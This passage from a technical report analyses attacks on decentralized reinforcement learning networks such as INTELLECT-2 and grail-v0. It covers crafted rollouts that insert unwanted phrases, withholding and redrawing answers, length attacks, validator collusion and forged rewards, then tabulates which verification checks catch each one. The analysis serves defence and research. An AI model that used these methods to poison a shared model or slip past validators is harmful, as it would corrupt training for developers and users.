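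A rollout network could likewise try to pay for usefulness by measuring how much a group of rollouts improves the policy. This would reduce the reward for sheer volume, but it wouldn't exclude a crafted rollout that contains a correct solution and an unwanted phrase. Early in training, such a rollout may teach the policy a lot about solving problems, so the network could pay the attacker well for it.

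Gensyn's network used a looser measure. Nodes earned participation points that counted toward a leaderboard, according to *RL Swarm*, the software's own page. Gensyn did not pay wages for these points, but participation acquired a cash value in December 2025, when the company announced a token sale that offered buyers bonus tokens based mostly on their participation in the test network. This could have encouraged people to run several nodes, or nodes that contributed little, but no published report seems to document either in RL Swarm.

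Gensyn no longer actively maintains RL Swarm. According to *Gensyn's Vision*, a profile by the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, Gensyn launched its main network on April 22, 2026, and its token a week later.

### Attackers who don't need the pay

grail-v0, a decentralized reinforcement learning system, was paying miners before Blagoev and colleagues published their paper in July 2026. They write in their ethics statement that, to the best of their knowledge, no active system of this kind pays its participants. That may have been true at publication, because Covenant AI had left Bittensor by then. No one is known to have used their attacks against grail-v0, though it had many of the same weaknesses.

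Templar Research argues that its miners were "strongly incentivized to remain honest", because validators penalized bad rollouts in the next window. This reasoning depends on miners caring mainly about tokens. If two hours of mining earn $100, a ban deters a miner who would save $20 by cheating, but does little to deter someone who expects to gain $10,000 by getting a shared model to import a software library that they control. A saboteur might also bet against the network's token and profit from the damage.

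*Game of Coding*, a theoretical study of decentralized computing, models participants who earn rewards only while the system keeps working, so even a dishonest one wants the system to accept its data. *Game of Coding* proves that under these conditions an adversary gains nothing by adding more identities. The proof does not cover an adversary who profits when the system fails.

Payment does make some attacks more expensive. In the earlier withholding example, the worker had to generate about two and a half times as many answers as it submitted. A small miner with fixed hardware would therefore submit 40% as many rollouts as before, and its score would fall by about 97% under the fourth-power rule. In the length attack, a miner that sampled 80 answers to fill a group of 12 would score about 0.05% as much as an honest miner with the same machines, before counting the extra time that long answers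 take. Because the scores also affect which miners the trainer trusts, an attacker could lose influence as well as money.

An attacker with enough money can make up for the rollouts it withholds by buying more hardware. With two and a half times as many machines as an honest competitor, it could submit as much and earn the same pay. It would lose only the cost of the extra machines, and the network's payments would cover part of the cost of the attack.

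Crafted rollouts could even take less compute than honest ones. An attacker doesn't have to generate the text with the assigned model, only run it through the model once to produce the proof. Jaghouar and colleagues report that INTELLECT-2's verifiers, which do this kind of single pass, can run up to 100 times faster than generation. If crafted rollouts passed all the other checks, an attacker could submit far more of them than an honest miner with the same hardware, and the fourth power would give the attacker most of the pay.

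Attackers who fail a check may treat the ban as a delay. A group of 21 identities could take turns, with one attacking in each window while the other 20 waited out their bans. This would work only if the trainer accepted a miner's rollouts as soon as its ban ended, which is unlikely because grail-v0 prioritizes miners with a good record. Against this attacker, keeping a long record of past failures would therefore protect the policy better than withholding pay.

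Validators can also undermine the penalties. Schilbe warns that validators in an open network may collude with miners. A validator that approves an accomplice's rollouts makes a ban less likely, and honest validators would have to outvote it or repeat its checks. On Bittensor, validators as a group receive the same share of a subnet's tokens as miners, which gives them a reason to protect the network, but an attacker with outside money could offer them more.

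## What checks on submitted rollouts can establish

Even an honest validator has only what a worker sends: the text of a rollout, a few reported numbers and perhaps a proof of computation. It can use these to try to support four claims, each of which includes the ones above it.

| Claim | Meaning | A case that breaks this claim but none above it |
|---|---|---|
| Processing | The right model processed these tokens | Sending text that only a different model has processed |
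| Sampling | The right model's own random sampling produced the tokens | Writing a text by hand, then running it through the right model |
| No redrawing | The worker drew each rollout only once | Drawing fifty answers and sending the sixteen it prefers |
| Completeness | The worker sent every rollout it was assigned | Drawing each answer once, then dropping whole groups |

Dropping whole groups is weaker than picking single answers, but it still biases training. Take the earlier example in which half of the answers are correct, half show an unrelated trait, and each group has eight answers. A worker that chooses each answer individually can give the trait a pull of 0.5 per group. A worker that must keep groups intact can still discard the half of its groups in which the trait is least correlated with correctness. The remaining groups have an average pull of about 0.14, a little over a quarter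 as much.

If all four claims hold, the selection probability $s(o)$ from the derivation on withholding is 1 for every rollout. The worker then cannot influence what the model writes in a given context.

### Hidden-state proofs

For each token it reads, a language model computes a hidden state, a list of thousands of numbers that it uses to predict the next token. A different model would compute different numbers, so a worker can show which model it ran by sending a fingerprint of its hidden states. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) introduced the fingerprint that INTELLECT-2 used. Every 32 tokens, the worker takes the 128 largest values in the final hidden state and packs them into 258 bytes. The validator runs the finished text through its own copy of the model in a single pass and compares the values.

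The match can't be exact because different machines round differently, so the method accepts limited differences. It uses the largest values because rounding mostly disturbs small ones. In tests on three models, it distinguished models, prompts and number formats without error, and honest proofs still passed when the validator used a different type of GPU. Jaghouar and colleagues report that making the proofs slowed generation by about 1%.

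Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), however, say in *DiFR* that the fixed thresholds fail to detect small changes such as quantization (storing weights with fewer bits). When they trained a separate classifier for each model, they could detect 4-bit quantization within a few tokens using the same kind of fingerprint.

grail-v0's fingerprint takes four bytes per token, half as much as TOPLOC's. The miner sorts the 32 largest values into buckets, multiplies them by random coefficients and adds up the results. The validator checks 16 positions. Templar Research calculates that a guess would pass at one position at most 0.16% of the time, and at all 16 about once in $2^{148}$ tries. This assumes that the sums are spread evenly over their range. Sums of random terms cluster around zero, so the true odds are probably somewhat better for the guesser, but guessing would still be hopeless.

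These odds don't cover a worker that runs the right model on text the model didn't generate. The validator computes its reference values from the submitted text, so any text passes if the worker has run the right model on it. Karvonen and colleagues call this a proof of "reconstructability" as opposed to authentic generation. The grail proof therefore shows only which checkpoint processed the text, not which one generated it. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), which describes the proof in a system for training 7-billion-parameter models, goes too far in concluding that miners can't submit rollouts generated by outdated checkpoints.

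The processing claim by itself is of little use to a trainer worried about bias, because the trainer will run the text through the right model anyway. Checking the claim mainly stops a worker from saving money by never loading that model.

### Token probabilities and endings

Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" a probability of 0.1. A worker that submits "no" hasn't necessarily cheated, because honest sampling produces it one time in ten. Evidence for the sampling claim has to come from many tokens. One natural measure compares how surprising each token is with how surprising the model expects it to be:

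$$S = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(-\log p_t - H_t\big)$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability of the submitted token and $H_t$ is the entropy at that position. Under honest sampling, $S$ averages zero, but its typical size grows with $\sqrt{T}$. If each token varies by about 1, a 1,000-token answer typically has an $S$ of about 32 in either direction. Five inserted tokens, each with a probability of 5%, would add at most 15, which is easy to miss. In the first 20 tokens, the typical variation is about 4.5, so the same insertion would stand out. This helps explain why grail-v0 tests the opening of an answer separately.

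The deployed tests are simpler. INTELLECT-2's validators look at the distribution of token probabilities, which should peak near 1. A second peak near 0 suggests that a smaller model wrote the text. Templar Research tried several statistics, including skewness and kurtosis, and found most of them too noisy. It settled on the 10th percentile of the probabilities and, in harder cases, the median. Neither team gives error rates. Average likelihood is probably not a safe measure against deliberate cheating. In Karvonen and colleagues' experiments, a detector that relied on it did little better than chance once the provider adjusted its settings to compensate.

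The stop token needs its own test because it determines how long an answer is. INTELLECT-2 requires this token to have a probability of at least 0.1, so the network itself excludes a few honest samples. If the honest policy gives the stop token a probability of 0.05 at some point, it will stop there one time in twenty, and the validator will reject the genuine rollout. grail-v0 requires only that the stop token's probability be consistent with the model.

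None of these tests can reveal redrawing from a single rollout, because a rollout that a worker picked from many is still a genuine sample. This is how the length attack by Blagoev and colleagues passed their likelihood check. Statistics over many groups could help if the validator knew which trait to look for. An honest worker would submit a perfectly sorted group like the one in the withholding example about once in 940 groups, so two in a row would be very suspicious. But the validator would have to guess which of countless possible traits the attacker chose.

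### Fixing the sampling randomness in advance

A better way to rule out redrawing is to take the random choices away from the worker. Most generation software picks a token by adding random noise to each candidate's score and taking the highest total:

$$o_t = \arg\max_i\, (\ell_i + \tau\, g_i)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the model's score for token $i$, $\tau$ is the temperature, and $g_i$ is noise from a generator that always produces the same output from the same *seed*. If the network derives each seed from, say, the step, the prompt and the answer's place in its group, each of the sixteen answers has essentially one valid version, and a worker that samples again gets the same text.

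Karvonen and colleagues used this principle to build a check called Token-DiFR. The verifier runs the submitted text through the model once, recreates the noise from the seed, and measures how far each submitted token falls short of the token it would have picked. The provider does no extra work. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest machines. With 8-billion-parameter models and a false-positive rate of 1%, the check reliably detected a wrong seed after 100 to 500 tokens. A long reasoning answer contains enough text for this test, but a short solution to a grade-school problem may not.

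A few altered tokens are harder to detect. One test simulated a fault that made the software choose at random between the two most likely tokens 1% of the time. With a 30-billion-parameter model on mixed hardware, the check's basic score could not distinguish this fault from variation between honest runs, but other ways of combining the token scores worked better.

The remaining 2% of tokens also give the worker some choice. In a 1,000-token answer, honest machines may produce different tokens in 20 places, usually because two candidates are nearly tied. The validator has to accept either candidate, and each leads to a different continuation. A seed check with a tolerance therefore greatly reduces the number of versions the worker can choose from, but still leaves more than one.

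The seed also has to come from someone other than the worker. In *EigenAI* (2026), a system for reproducible inference, the operator's receipt records the seed, and anyone can confirm that the output matches it. But if the operator could choose the seed, the receipt doesn't show how many others the operator tried first. No decentralized reinforcement learning network appears to have fixed its sampling seeds. Doing so would require every worker to use the same sampling procedure, which conflicts with grail-v0's policy of letting miners write their own software. Token-DiFR's developers have not tested it on speculative decoding, which miners might want to use to generate rollouts faster.

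Cryptographic proofs can show that a rollout followed the sampling rule without anyone rerunning the model, but they take a lot of computation to produce. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports 450 seconds of GPU time to prove one response from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. At that rate, proving the 4,096 rollouts in one INTELLECT-2 step would take about 21 days of GPU time, even with such a small model. Older methods were much slower. Ong and colleagues estimate that zkLLM would need about 23 days to prove a single 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model.

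Song's default settings also tolerate violations of the sampling rule in just under half of the tokens. These settings are designed to catch companies that secretly serve a cheaper model, and an inserted phrase would fall far below the limit. Lowering the limit to a tenth makes the proof take about 6.6 times the resources, and a five-token phrase in a 100-token answer would still be within it. Song also explicitly does not cover providers that keep redrawing their own random number.

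### Reproducing a computation exactly

The seed check needs a tolerance because two machines usually don't compute identical values. Computers round after every addition, so the order of additions affects the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, $(10^8 + 1) - 10^8$ gives 0, while $(10^8 - 10^8) + 1$ gives 1. The order can depend on the type of GPU, the software, and how many requests the machine handles at once (the batch size). *LLM-42* (2026) reports that such differences rarely change the next token, but when they do, the rest of the answer diverges.

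| Approach | What matched exactly | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Operations that ignore batch size, from the company Thinking Machines Lab | 1,000 runs of a 235-billion-parameter model | Estimates range from about 20% to 61.5% |
| RepOps, a software library from Gensyn | Results across different hardware | About 60% for a 1-billion-parameter model |
| Recording the original conditions | Repeated runs on the same type of GPU | One extra number per model pass |

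*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the overhead of the first approach at 61.5% for the initial version and about 34% after developers of SGLang, a popular generation program, improved it. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) puts the loss at about 20%. These methods are moving into ordinary use, and *Vosti* (2026) lists vLLM, SGLang and DeepSeek among the systems that have adopted related modes.

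Cankaya argues that most of this overhead is unnecessary. Unmodified software gave identical results whenever the GPU type, model weights, software versions, division of work between GPUs and batch size were the same, except in a few operations that add numbers in whatever order they arrive. A verifier who knows these conditions can therefore repeat the computation exactly. Cankaya also did this without a GPU, using a program that imitates the GPU's rounding. In a test with 4,000 tokens, the program reproduced all 71 million values for one part of a 4-billion-parameter model.

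The batch size for rollouts would have to be fixed as well as recorded. If a worker is allowed to choose any batch size, small rounding differences can change which token is selected when two are nearly tied, so the same seed can still produce several valid rollouts.

Differences in hardware are a bigger obstacle for volunteer networks. EigenAI's 10,000 test runs matched exactly on two machines with H100 GPUs, but results from an older A100 differed slightly. Its developers therefore suggest a separate pool of verifiers for each type of chip. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports identical results across three generations of GPUs, but only for a model's linear layers.

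RepOps is designed for mixed hardware and is part of *Verde* (2025), a system in which two providers do the same job. If their results differ, a referee finds the first operation on which they disagree and repeats only that one. This at least doubles the computation and works only if at least one provider is honest. According to Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production*, a verifier can instead check generated text in a single pass. This takes much less computation, but in a rollout network the check would support the sampling claim only if the seed were also known.

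### A record of assigned work

Even exact recomputation can check only the rollouts that workers submit. Gensyn's *Introducing REE* describes receipts that tie a job's inputs to an output that others can reproduce, but a worker can generate a valid receipt and never share it. The network needs a list of expected rollouts to detect that one is missing.

INTELLECT-2's rule for assigning prompts comes close to such a list, since a worker can't skip a prompt. If the rule also fixed the sampling seed, the worker could neither resample a group nor skip it. It could still stop working for the rest of the step after an unfavorable result. To make that visible, workers would have to commit to a set amount of work before learning their seeds.

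A missing rollout wouldn't prove bad intent, since machines crash and long answers arrive late. But if seeds are fixed and the computation is reproducible, another worker can generate the missing rollout. A network that lost 5% of its rollouts could recover them with roughly 5% more computation, or somewhat more if the missing ones were long. It could also regenerate a random sample of them to check whether one worker's missing rollouts differed from those it sent. If crashes were random, the two sets should be similar. If the missing answers were mostly wrong ones with a certain trait, the validator would have good evidence of withholding.

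Trusted hardware could offer another check by recording every draw in a log that the owner can't edit. Gensyn points out that most GPUs lack this feature and that researchers have found vulnerabilities in early versions of the technology.

### Spot checks and delay

A validator doesn't have to check everything. If a fraction $p$ of a worker's rollouts are false and the validator checks $k$ of them at random, it finds at least one with probability

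$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If 5% of a worker's rollouts are false, 59 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one, however many rollouts the worker submitted. Someone who cheats to save money has to cheat often, so checking a sample works well against them. It works much less well against an attacker who needs only a fixed number of false rollouts. In supervised experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents were enough for an attack. If 250 false rollouts were hidden among a million, a validator would need about 12,000 checks to have a 95% chance of finding one.

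The formula also assumes that the check catches every bad rollout it examines. The likelihood check by Blagoev and colleagues caught 21.5% of false-arithmetic rollouts. At that rate, the number of checks needed rises from 59 to 277. A test with a 1% false-positive rate would also flag about 41 of the 4,096 rollouts in an INTELLECT-2 step even if all of them were honest, so a single flag can't justify a ban.

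Workers must not know in advance what the validator will check. In *VeriLLM* (2025), each worker first publishes a cryptographic commitment to its hidden states. The system then combines all the commitments into a public random number that selects the positions to check. By then, no one can change an answer without breaking the commitment.

A check can keep a bad rollout from affecting the model only if it finishes before the model trains on that rollout. After that, a failed check can still punish the worker, but it can't undo the update. INTELLECT-2 checked files before training on them. In grail-v0, training and validation run at the same time, and Templar Research argues that a cheat can affect only one window. The main grail-v0 run made about 320 updates in 100 windows, or roughly three per window, which is far fewer than the 20 or so iterations the inserted phrase needed to spread.

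But validators check only some miners in each window. If they had a 20% chance of catching a particular cheat in each window, it would last five windows on average, or about 16 updates. A ban also doesn't remove what the policy has already learned. The trainer could return to an earlier checkpoint and repeat the updates without the rejected rollouts, but the published design doesn't appear to include this step.

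### Which attacks each check can catch

In the table below, M marks a published measurement, R marks an operator's report without error rates, and I marks an inference from how the check works. The inferences about seeds assume exact recomputation, and "caught" applies only to rollouts that a validator checks.

| Manipulation | Hidden-state proof | Token-probability tests | Fixed seed | Fixed seed and record of assigned work |
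|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit copy of the model | Caught (M) | Caught (M) | Caught (M) | Caught (I) |
| Smaller model's text with the right model's proof | Missed (R) | Caught (R) | Caught (I) | Caught (I) |
| Altered opening | Missed (R) | Caught (R) | Caught (I) | Caught (I) |
| Inserted phrase | Missed (I) | 100% caught (M) | Caught (I) | Caught (I) |
| False arithmetic | Missed (I) | 21.5% caught (M) | Caught (I) | Caught (I) |
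| Length attack | Missed (I) | Missed (M) | Caught (I) | Caught (I) |
| Withholding single answers | Missed (I) | Missed (I) | Caught (I) | Caught (I) |
| Withholding whole groups | Missed (I) | Missed (I) | Missed (I) | Caught (I) |
| False token probabilities | Missed (I) | Caught (I) | Caught (I) | Caught (I) |
| False rewards | Missed (I) | Missed (I) | Missed (I) | Missed (I) |
| Forged tool outputs | Missed (I) | Missed (I) | Missed (I) | Missed (I) |

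The measured rates for the phrase, arithmetic and length attacks come from Blagoev and colleagues' likelihood check, not from the tests that INTELLECT-2 and grail-v0 used. Nearly everything in the last two columns is inferred, because no one seems to have tested seeded sampling against a hostile rollout worker.

False rewards and forged tool outputs pass every check in the table because the four claims cover only the text the model writes. If a validator reruns the model on a forged search result with the right seed, it gets the same tokens the worker submitted.
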